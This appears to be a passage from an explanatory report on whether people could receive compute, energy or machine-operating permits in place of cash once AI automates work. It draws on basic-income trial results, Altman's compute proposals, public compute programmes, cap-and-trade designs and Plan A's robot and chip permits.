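Altman helped to fund the largest recent American trial of cash payments before he suggested sharing out compute. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments through the research organisation OpenResearch, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. The trial randomly assigned 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, starting in November 2020, and a control group of 2,000 to receive $50 a month.

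Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* that people given unconditional cash spent at least $310 a month more than the control group. The true figure is probably higher, because people tend to under-report spending. Spending rose in nearly every category, with the largest dollar increases in food, rent and transport. OpenResearch reports that one recipient spent almost $7,000 on a court case to get child support. A monthly allotment of electricity or compute would have helped her only if she could sell it.

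The payments also led people to work somewhat less. In the January 2026 revision of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) estimate that recipients' other income was about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's. Their labour market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower, and they worked one to two hours less a week. They mostly used the time for leisure and did not find better jobs. Reported well-being improved in the first year but then returned to the control group's level.

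When people work less because they receive cash, output and tax revenue fall today. That loss would matter much less under full automation, when machines could do the work. A resource claim that people could sell would probably also lead them to work less, since it too would give them income without requiring work. The trial cannot show whether it would, because it compared a large cash payment with a small one and gave nobody goods.

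The results on saving are less favorable to cash. Bartik and colleagues found almost no change in net worth, because a modest rise in savings came with a similar rise in debt. Trammell and Ho question whether people could simply use a basic income to buy their own capital, partly because many might save too little. The trial's results are consistent with that concern, although its participants were young and poor and knew the money would stop after three years. Trammell and Ho's other reasons for giving people capital directly are that a state might manage it more cheaply and that wide ownership might protect everyone from concentrated power.

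### Which reasons apply to compute, energy and land?

Protection against price rises is a poor reason to give people compute. The test from India requires that money matter most to people when the resource is expensive, but under full automation wages would be lowest, and money would matter most, when compute was cheap. A fixed allotment would still protect people who relied on AI every day, but only for the amount of compute they used.

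Needs for compute also vary widely. Most people would have little use for 1,000 chip-hours a year, while a few researchers could use a million, so an equal ration without resale would waste a great deal of compute. There is a stronger case for providing compute directly if a few companies could keep AI prices high. Public data centres that served citizens might bring those prices down, whereas credits to spend with the same companies would add no supply. And if people came to need AI for medical advice or legal help, Tobin's reasoning would support an equal minimum for everyone, though this would be worth far too little to live on.

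The established arguments for providing goods instead of cash apply best to energy. Everyone needs some, poor households have little room to cut back, and data centres could outbid them in a shortage. A basic electricity allotment would protect these households, as would cash payments that rise with energy prices. A flat allotment would be too small for households that heat a large family home with electricity or run medical equipment. Letting others sell their surplus would help these households get more power, but they would have to pay for it.

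Owning the land they live on protects people against rising prices because they do not pay rent. This supports giving people a secure home, but not 70 acres of distant pasture, which would help a city tenant only if she could rent it out or sell it. A government also cannot create more land the way it can build more power stations. It could lower rents by releasing public land for housing where a few landlords control the supply, but transferring title to existing plots would not increase the amount of land.

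## How would a personal allotment of compute work?

Sam Altman has described his idea in interviews, a few sentences at a time, and has changed it each time. No version includes a budget or rules for running it.

### Altman's three versions

In May 2024, Altman wondered on the *All-In* podcast whether "universal basic compute" might be better than basic income. He had become interested in basic income in 2016 because he thought people would make good decisions if given money. Under the new idea, everyone would receive a "productivity slice" instead of dollars, according to Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*. This would be a share of the compute behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, which people could use, resell or donate to cancer research.

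Altman offered a larger version in *#599* (2025), a July episode of the comedian Theo Von's podcast, This Past Weekend. Von asked how people would support themselves if a few companies owned the AI. Altman said everyone might get a very capable model free and grow richer by using it, in which case it wouldn't matter who owned the computers. But if most of the value went to the owners, he thought society would have to share it out. For that case he imagined AI systems producing 20 quintillion tokens a year. Twelve quintillion would go to "the normal capitalistic system", and the world's 8 billion people would divide the other eight quintillion equally, to use, sell or pool. He said he was making up the number and that the idea might be bad.

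By spring 2026 Altman had lost some of his faith in basic income and wanted "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as Weeks quotes him in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*. He was speaking on the podcast *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, in an episode released on 29 April. In a policy paper that month, OpenAI had divided the idea into a public wealth fund, which would give citizens a stake in AI-driven growth, and a "Right to AI", which would put access to AI on the same level as access to electricity and the internet.

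The 2024 version is a claim on one company's product, the 2025 version is a share of what every AI system produces, and the 2026 version might be ownership of the assets themselves. Altman's reason for preferring compute to cash fits only the 2026 version. He told Von that he would want an ownership share in something that would compound, not just a monthly cheque. Tokens do not compound, and people who receive them own none of the chips or software that will produce next year's tokens, so they have to rely on somebody to send more.

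### A billion tokens or a trillion?

Altman's 2025 figures would give each person a billion tokens, not the trillion he said, because 8 quintillion (8 × 10^18) tokens divided among 8 billion people is 10^9 each. Giving everyone a trillion would take 8 sextillion tokens a year, 400 times as many as he had imagined for the whole world.

| | A billion tokens each | A trillion tokens each |
|---|---|---|
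| Tokens needed for 8 billion people | 8 quintillion a year | 8 sextillion a year |
| Speed, if the AI never stopped writing | 32 tokens a second | 32,000 tokens a second |
| Value per person at $1 per million tokens | $1,000 a year | $1 million a year |
| Value for everyone at that price | $8 trillion a year | $8 quadrillion a year |

Even a billion tokens a year is more than most people could use themselves. It amounts to about 32 tokens a second, day and night, which is several times faster than people usually read. The holder would have to run software agents in the background to use the whole allotment, or sell most of it.

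The price of $1 per million tokens is a round number used for illustration, and actual prices vary by model. At that price, a trillion tokens for everyone would be worth roughly 70 times the world's current annual economic output. People could receive that many only if the price fell to a tiny fraction of a dollar per million, and each person's trillion tokens would then be worth far less than $1 million.

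The number of tokens is therefore a poor guide to income. Altman's plan would give individuals 40% of the world's tokens (8 of every 20), so their income would depend on how much the world spends on tokens. The chip-hours Maria received in the earlier examples were worth $2,740 a year. For everyone on Earth to get that much, the 40% would have to sell for $22 trillion, so world spending on tokens would have to reach $55 trillion, nearly half of current world output. AI may one day account for that much of the economy, but until it did, a share of the world's tokens would replace few wages in rich countries.

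It also matters whether the law guarantees the 40% share or the billion tokens. According to the newsletter The AI Corner, Altman has said that the price of a given level of intelligence falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, a fixed number of tokens would soon be worth very little.

### Schemes that give access to AI

Other, more modest proposals would give people the use of AI, not an income from it. *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026) calls for a "Token Floor", a monthly allocation of AI tokens for every American. Congress would set up an AI Access Fund, and the Treasury would buy tokens in bulk from certified providers. People could use their allocation on any certified model. The money could come from a charge on the revenue of the largest AI companies, or from the Universal Service Fund, which already supports broadband access.

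Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, worries most about people who face better-equipped opponents, such as tenants, who usually don't have a lawyer when their landlords do. He cites a finding that having a lawyer lowers a person's chance of deportation by 35 percentage points. He also cites a Stanford study in which law professors preferred AI's answers to complex legal questions over other professors' answers 75% of the time. The deportation figure concerns human lawyers, and the Stanford study compared written answers rather than results in court, so neither shows that tokens would prevent evictions or deportations. A tenant may also need someone to speak at the hearing.

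The journalist James O'Malley reaches a similar view from his own experience in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue* (2026). He reports that he pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and still runs out, after which he may have to wait hours or days to use it again. Five times the allowance would cost $100 a month, more than he feels he can afford. He expects the intelligence a person can apply to a task to become their own plus that of the AI they can pay for. If AI agents become as necessary as smartphones, people who can't afford them will be at a disadvantage in everything from managing money to arguing with the government about benefits.

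His argument depends on compute staying scarce and expensive, as he acknowledges. If prices fall as fast as Altman thinks, usage that costs $100 this year will cost $10 next year. But part of the disadvantage is relative, so cheaper tokens would not remove it. A tenant with last year's model may still lose to a landlord with this year's. An equal allocation would not remove it either, because the landlord could buy more compute.

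A floor would cost a lot, but no more than some existing government programmes. At retail prices, buying the $20-a-month plan for about 340 million Americans would cost $82 billion a year, and the $100-a-month plan would cost $408 billion, before any bulk discount.

*Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* (Girishankar, 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes an "AI Homestead" policy. The policy would help people retrain, move for work and start businesses. It would also treat data as an asset and give communities access to compute. Residents would have no individual portion of that compute to sell or withhold, so this access is not a resource claim in the sense used here. Girishankar describes the policy as a "wages-to-wealth ladder", but under full automation most people would have no wages to turn into wealth.

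Governments already give away a good deal of compute, mostly for research. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, survey the main programmes:

| Programme | What it provides | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot (United States) | Time on government supercomputers and donated cloud credits, about 5,000 H100s' worth | Researchers, educators, students, nonprofits and some small businesses |
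| ACCESS (United States) | Time on advanced computing systems | Researchers who apply |
| Empire AI (New York) | High-performance computing | The state's leading universities |
| National computing network (China) | Paid time on linked data centres and supercomputers | Universities, researchers and companies |
| EuroHPC (European Union) | Free time on shared supercomputers | Researchers, public bodies, and companies that agree to publish their results |
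| India AI Mission | A marketplace for cloud compute | Researchers, students and entrepreneurs |

Some Chinese cities issue compute vouchers, which cover part of a company's bill for data-centre time. California has considered a public cluster called CalCompute for researchers and startups, but the 2025 bill that proposed it only set up a commission to study the idea.

Nagar and Eaves argue that public compute is justified because universities and nonprofits produce knowledge that everyone can use but that earns them little money. This argument supports giving compute to people who will use it to benefit others. It doesn't support giving everyone the same amount, which none of the programmes in the table does.

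They are also tiny compared with what a universal allotment would need. If NAIRR's 5,000 chips ran all year and Americans shared the time equally, each person would get about eight minutes. Giving everyone 1,000 hours would take 39 million H100s, nearly 8,000 times as many. At one kilowatt each, those chips would draw 39 gigawatts, about as much as 39 large nuclear reactors produce.

India's experience suggests that low demand could be a problem as well as supply. The country planned to offer more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI, as public infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). Yet in October 2026 Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* described India's domestic compute as severely underused despite subsidised rates. If companies and researchers leave subsidised chips idle, most citizens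 would probably leave even more of their allotted computing time unused, unless they could sell it easily.

### Tokens, chip-hours or operations

A law that granted everyone compute would first need a unit for measuring it. Tokens are the unit AI users already see. According to Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman said that every AI company's business would come to look like selling tokens. But a supplier that owed each citizen a billion tokens could save money by producing them with a small model.

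Frazier's plan has a similar difficulty, because people could choose the model. If one federal token bought one token from any provider, people would pick the most expensive model and the Treasury would pay for it. The programme would therefore need exchange rates. A token from a large model might use up ten federal tokens, for example. Once those rates followed market prices, a federal token would be money that people could spend only on AI.

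Chip-hours are harder to dilute, and researchers already use them. The think tank Brookings reports that most recipients in NAIRR's first round of awards asked for some GPU hours. Researchers can run software on a bare chip, but most people would have to hire someone to do it. One chip is also too small for the largest models. O'Malley notes that answering a single ChatGPT query briefly takes something like a whole rack of computers. On a rack of 50 chips, Maria's 1,000 chip-hours would last 20 hours. To use them steadily over a year, she would have to share racks with thousands of other people, and a company would have to schedule the sharing.

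Counting operations would avoid tying the claim to a chip that will soon be obsolete. Nagar and Eaves treat 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77 billion billion operations a second) as equal to roughly 5,000 H100s, or about 750 trillion operations a second per chip. At that rate, Maria's 1,000 hours come to 2.7 × 10^21 operations. The law would still have to specify the precision of the arithmetic, since a chip can do more operations a second at lower precision. It would also have to count the operations a chip actually performs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

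None of these units guarantees a good model. When Altman suggested the slice of GPT-7, OpenAI still found GPT-4-level technology too expensive to offer free users, as Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* reported. Fourteen months later he was testing GPT-5. A right to a named model would be outdated within a year or two. A right to a provider's best model would last longer, but a company could keep its strongest system for private customers and call the second-strongest its best. Regulators could set a minimum score on independent tests and raise it every year. Holders of chip-hours could also run any model they could download, without an AI company's permission.

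### Saving it, selling it and claiming it once

Nobody can store an hour of chip time, but a provider can let people carry unused tokens forward. This is a promise to do the computing later, and it could be hard to keep if millions of people saved their tokens to use in the same week. Usually, though, the provider would gain from the delay. With costs falling tenfold a year, a token saved for a year costs a tenth as much to produce, while the holder loses about as much in resale value as the provider saves.

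Monthly expiry would suit Frazier's monthly allocation and prevent a build-up of unused claims, but it would penalise people who forgot about them. A better rule might be to sell whatever the holder has not used or reserved by a certain date and send them the money. This would keep the chips in use, and people with no interest in compute would not have to sell their claims themselves.

Resale also needs a market with enough buyers. If the only buyers were a few large cloud companies that paid 20% below the market price, Maria would get $2,082 for 950 spare hours instead of $2,603. An exchange that grouped small allotments into standard contracts and took bids from anyone could reduce the discount. According to a commentary in Fortune (2025), the Chinese government has announced a state-run exchange to catalogue and market compute, though the exchange is not for personal allotments.

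Administrators would also have to make sure that each person claimed only once. If an allotment were worth $1,000 a year, a fraudster who registered 50 times would collect $50,000 a year. A national scheme could use existing records, such as social security numbers. Altman's scheme for 8 billion people, like a worldwide cash payment, would need identification that works everywhere, including for people without papers. One of his other projects, Worldcoin, scans people's irises for this purpose and gave $50 in cryptocurrency to those who signed up. TechSpot reported that by 2024 Spain, France and Portugal had temporarily banned Worldcoin over privacy and Kenya had told it to stop operating.

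### Who would own the data centres?

A government could provide the allotments in three ways, and each puts the cost somewhere different.

The government could buy compute from companies, as Frazier suggests. A thousand H100-hours for every American would cost about $930 billion a year at October 2026 prices, if the order did not push the price up. Taxpayers would pay for it, and the companies would gain a very large customer.

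It could instead require data centre owners to hand over part of their compute. Paying customers would cover the cost, as with the 10% claim described earlier. At the 40% share in Altman's 2025 example, their prices would have to rise by about 67%. Owners would have a strong reason to build in countries without such a rule.

The government could also own the machines. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants tighter limits on data centre construction, proposes public ownership of all data centres on federal land. Public research institutions would run them for research, not for personal allotments. A public operator could offer citizens a choice of models and would have no shareholders to favour, but it would have to keep buying chips. At the 18% annual loss of value in Wossnig's simulation, a government that spent $100 billion on equipment would have to spend about $18 billion a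 year to maintain its value. A legislature could save money by skipping the replacements. Citizens would be much less likely to notice this than a smaller cheque, because they would keep the same number of chip-hours while the chips became more outdated.

### Why not just give people money?

In both of Altman's detailed versions, people could sell their allotment and spend the money on whatever they liked. As long as the market works and the price doesn't fall much, this answers Weeks's objection that nobody can pay rent with compute, and the same complaint about food that a Slashdot reader made when Altman first suggested the idea. But if an allotment lost half its value in the month its owner's rent went up, selling it might not cover the rent.

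Most people would probably sell their allotment, and they would then receive the monthly cheque that Altman said he did not want, with more risk and paperwork.

An allotment of compute gives people more than the equivalent cash only when money can't buy compute. A defender could reply that choosing what to do with the compute is valuable in itself. A thousand people who pooled 1,000 hours each would have a million chip-hours for a research project or, in Altman's example, a work of art. But with cash they could pool $2.74 million and rent the same chips. The allotment would matter more during shortages, when Frazier reports that the largest companies are first in line for additional tokens. A small buyer may then find that the supplier has nothing left at any normal price. A legal right to capacity would put citizens ahead of that queue. This would help a small business or a group of researchers,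 but it is a reason to reserve some compute for the public rather than to give everyone an income in it.

The most serious objection is that an allotment could make people dependent on the company that supplies it. Another Slashdot reader compared Altman to the farm lobby, which likes welfare programmes that spend money on its products. Weeks contrasts citizens, who can vote to change a government payment, with customers, who have to accept what the company offers. Frazier also rejects a scheme built on one company's model, and would let people use their tokens with any certified provider.

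Weeks compares cash from a legislature with compute from a company, which confuses what people receive with who provides it. A legislature could create a compute allotment, and a company could pay people in cash. Voters would have as much say over a public compute programme as over a public basic income. Compute suppliers would have an interest in the programme and might help protect it from cuts, though they would also lobby for rules that suited them.

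Letting people switch suppliers gives them only limited power. Someone who can take their tokens to any of five providers can leave one that treats them badly, but can't escape a restriction that all five adopt. Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, argues that inequality in AI now depends less on who can use it and more on who can produce it.

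## Could rights to use energy or run machines be rationed and shared out?

A permit to run a machine or use a unit of energy has value because the law forbids doing so without one. It therefore needs no supplier, unlike an allotment of compute, which is worthless unless somebody supplies the compute.

Governments already ration the right to pollute through a method called cap and trade. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes its usual form, in which a public body limits companies' total emissions for the year, issues allowances that add up to that limit, and heavily penalises any company that emits more than its allowances cover. Companies can trade allowances but cannot create new ones.

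### How a cap produces an income

Imagine a country of 10 million adults where firms would like to run 3 million robots. Owning and running a robot costs $30,000 a year. With 3 million in use, each would earn just enough to cover that cost. Suppose the government allows only 1 million, and the shortage raises what each robot earns to $50,000 a year. Firms will then pay up to $20,000 for a one-year permit. The permits are worth $20 billion a year in total, or $2,000 for each adult.

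The government could auction the permits and send every adult $2,000, or it could give every adult a tenth of a permit, which they could sell to a firm for $2,000. If the market works well, the number of robots, shop prices and each person's income will be the same under both methods.

The money comes from customers, who pay $50,000 for work that costs $30,000. Citizens are customers too, so they pay for part of their own dividend. The country also goes without 2 million robots whose work would have been worth more than it cost. Land is naturally scarce, but the government creates this scarcity of robots. A cap is therefore a wasteful way to raise money unless there is another reason to limit robots, such as slowing job losses or keeping powerful AI under control.

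The payment depends heavily on the cap. In this example, each extra million robots lowers the permit price by $10,000:

| Robots allowed | Permit price | Total value | Per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $20,000 | $20 billion | $2,000 |
| 1.5 million | $15,000 | $22.5 billion | $2,250 |
| 2 million | $10,000 | $20 billion | $2,000 |
| 2.5 million | $5,000 | $12.5 billion | $1,250 |
| 3 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |

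A government that wanted the largest possible dividend would cap the number of robots at 1.5 million, half as many as firms would like to run. People who lived on the dividend might oppose a looser cap even if cheaper goods would more than make up for the smaller dividend.

Permits have a clear advantage over a fixed allotment of chip-hours, which loses value as machines get cheaper. The price of a permit can rise as machines improve. If robots improved enough for each to earn $70,000 under the same cap, the permit price would rise from $20,000 to $40,000. Citizens would receive more as machines took over more work, as long as the government did not raise the cap too quickly.

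### When it matters who sells the permits

Ten million people with a tenth of a permit each would need brokers to sell them, and if the brokers kept 10%, each adult would receive $1,800 instead of $2,000. Citizens would also be selling to a few large companies that know the market far better than they do. If the government instead sold the permits in a single auction, it could set a minimum price.

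On the other hand, citizens who hold permits can refuse to sell them, whereas with an auction only the government can decide to sell fewer. Suppose the cap is 2 million robots and an organised group of citizens withholds a quarter of the permits. If the price then rises from $10,000 to $15,000, the remaining 1.5 million permits bring in $22.5 billion instead of $20 billion. An unsold permit earns nothing, so the group would have to compensate members who held back.

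Auction revenue also passes through the treasury, which may spend it on something else. Giving permits directly to citizens avoids that step, although a legislature could still reduce their allocation or issue more permits. As a compromise, a public broker could sell each citizen's permits unless the citizen asked to keep them.

Many existing schemes give the permits to companies instead. Bornstein and Bedi report that the European Union, China, California and South Korea give out free pollution permits, mainly to discourage companies from moving to places with laxer rules. A company that gets a permit free may still charge customers as if it had paid, because it could have sold the permit. In the robot example, the firms would keep the $20 billion.

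Trading by itself does not spread the gains. Iceland originally gave its fishing quotas to boat owners. Aspelund (2025) found that introducing trading raised productive firms' share of the catch by 15 percentage points, shifted income from lower-paid to higher-paid workers and reduced total demand for labour by 12%.

### Energy certificates and carbon allowances

An early plan for sharing out energy did not let people trade their shares. Technocracy, a North American movement that was most popular during the Depression, wanted engineers to run the economy and energy certificates to replace money. Under the system described in the *Technocracy Study Course* (1934), written largely by the geologist M. King Hubbert, engineers would measure the energy available for making consumer goods and services and divide it equally among adults. The price of a good would be the energy it took to produce.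 Only the person named on a certificate could spend it, and it would expire after two years.

Expiry would have kept claims in line with output and prevented anyone from building up a fortune. But prices based on energy use don't reflect any other kind of scarcity. Two identical flats take the same energy to build, so one by the sea would cost the same as one beside a motorway, and officials would have to decide who got the flat by the sea. Full automation could make this problem worse if good locations stayed scarce while machines made almost everything else plentiful.

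David Fleming, an English economist, kept the equal shares but added a market. Under the tradable energy quotas he developed from 1996, people would need units to buy fuel and electricity, one for each kilogram of carbon dioxide the energy released. Every adult would receive the same number of units free. These would cover households' share of national emissions, about 40%, and the government would auction the rest to companies and public bodies. A driver would hand over units along with money when buying petrol. The petrol station would pass the units to its supplier, and so on until they returned to the government.

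Fleming wanted to share out a shrinking energy budget fairly, not to replace wages. If machines came to use 90% of a country's energy, a free allocation based on household use would cover only the other 10%. To give people an income, the government would have to issue all the energy units to citizens and make companies buy the units they need from them.

The British government considered a similar idea, personal carbon allowances, which would have covered home energy and personal travel. A 2008 study by its environment department, Defra, found that about 71% of households in the bottom three tenths of the income distribution would gain, because poorer people usually use less energy. However, about 2.1 million households in this group would lose, many of them in large or rural homes.

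Defra also estimated that the scheme would cost between £700 million and £2 billion to set up and £1–2 billion a year to run. With 50 million adults, the running cost would be £20–40 per adult each year. If an adult's yearly allowance was four tonnes and carbon sold for £25 a tonne, the allowance would be worth only £100. Defra called the idea "ahead of its time" and did not pursue it.

Much of this cost comes from giving everyone a carbon account and equipping every petrol station to deduct from it. A government could instead sell mandatory permits to a small number of fuel suppliers and pay the proceeds to citizens. Supporters of personal allowances say a personal budget makes people think about their energy use in a way that a higher price does not.

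The Finnish city of Lahti tested this in 2019 and 2020 with an app that gave volunteers a weekly carbon budget for travel. Those who stayed within it earned virtual euros to spend on local rewards. About a third of users said they had cut their emissions. But they were volunteers reporting their own behaviour, and the pandemic kept many people at home.

### Free electricity and income from the sun

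Since 2003, South Africa has offered 50 kilowatt-hours of free electricity a month to poor households connected to the grid. That is enough for lights, a small television, some ironing and an electric kettle. The allowance would be worth $10 a month at the 20 cents per kilowatt-hour used in earlier examples, but households cannot sell what they don't use.

The programme shows the limits of entitling households to an amount of electricity that then has to be delivered. A household without a connection gets nothing, and during South Africa's years of rolling blackouts, even connected households often had no power. Municipalities also have to register the households that qualify, and many eligible families have never received the benefit. An equal payment to everyone would avoid that last problem.

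Shinan, a county of islands off the south-west coast of South Korea, shares out income from electricity rather than the electricity itself. Under a 2018 ordinance, developers of solar and wind farms must let residents take a stake of up to 30% in a project. Residents join a cooperative, which pays them every quarter, mostly in vouchers for local shops. The first payments, in 2021, ranged from 120,000 to 510,000 won per person ($100–450), depending on the island and how close people lived to the panels.

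Residents have strong bargaining power because developers need the county's land and approval. But some of the money comes from electricity customers elsewhere, because the national government gives extra renewable energy certificates to projects that residents invest in. Only people who live near suitable sites can get this kind of income.

| | What people get | Can they sell it? | Has anyone tried it? |
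|---|---|---|---|
| Energy certificates | An equal share of the energy behind consumer goods | No | No |
| Tradable energy quotas | An equal share of households' part of a carbon budget | Yes | No |
| Personal carbon allowances | An equal allowance for home energy and travel | Yes | Only in small voluntary trials |
| Free basic electricity | 50 kilowatt-hours a month per poor household | No | South Africa, since 2003 |
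| Shinan's solar income | A share of local projects' income | They already receive money or vouchers | Shinan, since 2021 |

Permits covering only data centres' energy would not raise much money for now. Bornstein and Bedi cite a projection that the world's data centres will use nearly 1,000 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, as well as a proposal to tax their electricity at 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Permits at that price would raise $52 billion a year, or $6.50 for each person on Earth. At $1 per kilowatt-hour, they would raise $125 per person if data centres still used as much electricity. Energy permits could replace wages only if machines used far more energy and their owners could pay far more for each unit.

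### The permits in Plan A

The most detailed permit scheme for machines is Plan A, the plan by Larsen and others mentioned earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents it as a year-by-year story. The group, a non-profit that also wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, describes it as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but does intend the effects in the story as predictions of what would happen if governments adopted the plan.

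In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040 instead of racing to build it. The countries that join the agreement restrict AI-run industry to special economic zones, where they can monitor one another. They also limit the growth of robot and compute production to fourfold a year.

By 2032, the American cap is 80 million robots and chips equivalent to 5 billion H100s. Firms want many more, so permits cost about $200,000 per robot. Even that might be cheap, because a robot that worked 8,000 hours a year and replaced labour costing $20 an hour would save $160,000 a year. The permit would pay for itself in 15 months, leaving aside the cost of the robot.

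Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* describes a future in which the American government pays most of the fees from robot and compute permits to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend. The dividend is $45,000 per person in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. The government also pays adults in other countries, except China, an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035.

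Paying $45,000 to each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost about $12 trillion, or roughly 40% of current annual US output. Whether robot permits could cover this depends on how often firms have to buy them. If the number of robots has quadrupled over the past year, 60 million of the 80 million are new.

| | Only new robots need a permit | Every robot needs one each year |
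|---|---|---|
| Permits sold | 60 million | 80 million |
| Revenue at $200,000 each | $12 trillion | $16 trillion |
| Revenue per American adult | $44,400 | $59,300 |

Robot permits alone could therefore raise nearly enough to pay the 2032 dividend, or more than enough. Charging $1,000 for a compute permit on each of the 5 billion H100-equivalents would raise another $5 trillion, or $18,500 per adult. Paying $1,200 each to 4 billion adults abroad would cost $4.8 trillion.

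The later dividends depend on extraordinary growth. Paying every American adult $1 million would cost $270 trillion, more than twice current world output. If the robot cap kept quadrupling, firms would add 3.84 billion robots in 2035, and permits priced at about $70,000 each would cover that cost. The country would then have more than 5 billion robots, or about 15 for every resident.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, gives different numbers in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where the dividend starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. The government ties the payment to the amount of compute, so it works something like a share in compute that pays out in money. The differences between the two accounts suggest that the exact figures deserve little weight.

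Power is another obstacle. At one kilowatt each, 5 billion H100s would need 5,000 gigawatts, about ten times average US electricity use today. Even if chips in 2032 did ten times as much work per watt, the same computing would still use about as much electricity as the whole country does now.

### Would the dividend be that large?

Economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI is improving explosively but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. If the American economy grew by 5% a year, it would produce about $42 trillion in 2032, and a $12 trillion dividend would take 29% of that. Permits could raise that much only if robots and chips already accounted for a large part of the economy.

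The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collects criticisms of the plan in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, also finds the economic projections too optimistic but thinks the plan could survive much slower growth. Its safety measures may survive, but slower growth would make the dividend much smaller. People would also need the dividend less, because slower automation would probably leave more of them in work.

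Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, doubts that the economy will grow by 50% in 2032 and objects to what he calls "state-administered scarcity rents". He also thinks Plan A's economic model moves too quickly from AI that can perform tasks to robots that are reliable and legal to use. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him at length and replies that the planners have explained their growth forecast in detail. One of the planners calls cap and trade "the maximally libertarian way to go about this regulation".

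Permit trading lets firms decide who runs the robots and what the robots do, which is very different from central planning. But the government still decides how many robots there can be, and a dividend paid from permit fees gives it a reason to keep that number low. Plan A at least sets a cap that rises quickly, although a later government could slow the increase.

The planners also expect AI companies to gain the most from automation. If these companies kept their pricing power, as in Wossnig's simulation, a dividend from permits would miss part of the income that automation creates.

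Other critics object to the controls themselves. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls the plan a "recipe for authoritarianism" and thinks it violates at least the spirit of the constitutional protections for free speech and privacy. The planners respond that the American government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to, and that their plan would let the public see too. This answers part of the objection, but a dividend that depends on monitoring would make the monitoring harder to end.

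The United States and China would have to agree on how to divide the permits. An equal number per person would give China about four times as many as the United States. A division based on existing robots would also favour China, which installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. The division would also determine how much each government could pay its citizens.

### A cap that would pay companies

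Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade scheme for AI computation to reduce emissions and help smaller companies and universities compete. It would pay no dividend. Large AI companies would receive free yearly allowances for the power they use to run models for customers, and training new models would be exempt. Efficient companies could sell their spare allowances or save them for later years.

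In their economic model, a company gains from using more computation, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. Let *x* be the amount it uses, *a* the cost of each unit, *b* the price of an allowance for one unit, and *k* a number that describes how quickly extra computation stops helping. The company's best choice is:

Without the scheme: x = (k / a)^(1/(k + 1))

With the scheme: x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

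If *k* is 1 and *a* is 0.01, the company uses 10 units. An allowance price of 0.03 raises the full cost of each unit to 0.04, so the company uses only 5.

The number of free allowances does not appear in the second formula. A company that receives many allowances uses as much computation as one that receives none, because it could sell any allowance it doesn't use. The government could therefore give the allowances to citizens and get the same reduction. Companies would lose the money that citizens gained, and some might move abroad as a result. Bornstein and Bedi call this "AI leakage", and avoiding it is their main reason for giving the allowances to companies.

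Their rules would not necessarily limit the total number of allowances, however. A company's allocation equals the amount of computation it does, multiplied by a standard for power use per operation and by an adjustment for its circumstances, so a company that does more computation receives more allowances. This would encourage efficiency, but allowances might never become scarce enough to give citizens much income.

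### What inspectors could measure

Fuel and grid electricity would be the easiest to ration, because relatively few companies supply them and meters already record sales. A data centre could avoid needing a permit for grid electricity by installing its own gas turbines or solar panels, so the law would have to cover power from every source. Inspectors could check gas deliveries and count solar panels from the air.

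New chips are also fairly easy to track. Alexander explains that only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a licensed data centre. Chips already in use are harder to find, but the planners estimate that governments could locate 98.5% of them using sales records and the visible size of large data centres.

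That would be more than good enough to fund a dividend, since losing 1.5% of the revenue would reduce a $45,000 payment by $675. It might not be good enough for safety. Alexander considers the possibility that a government could use the missing 1.5% to train dangerous military AI in secret, though in this account the planners calculate that the government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way.

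Consumer electronics leave another gap. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, someone might be able to gather enough consumer hardware without attracting attention if production grew several times over. Under Plan A, if output was heading for about twice its current level, governments would require permits for consumer chips, redesign the chips so that they could not train AI, or both.

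Robots would be the hardest to count. Many companies could build them from ordinary motors and sensors, and robots could eventually build other robots. The law would also have to say whether a self-driving lorry or an automated warehouse counts as one robot, several or none. If one large machine could do the work of three ordinary robots, its owner would need one permit instead of three and save $400,000. Fishing authorities had the same problem when they limited the number of boats and owners built bigger ones. Permits based on motor power or working capacity would be harder to get around in this way, but officials would find power and capacity harder to measure.

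Plan A's special economic zones would help with factories, because inspectors could check what enters and leaves. They would be less useful for robots that clean homes or care for patients, which have to work where people live. If only one country introduced permits, it might import goods from robot factories abroad instead. It could charge importers for the robots used to make each shipment, but customs officers would need a way to find out how many there were.

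## What happened when governments gave people land?

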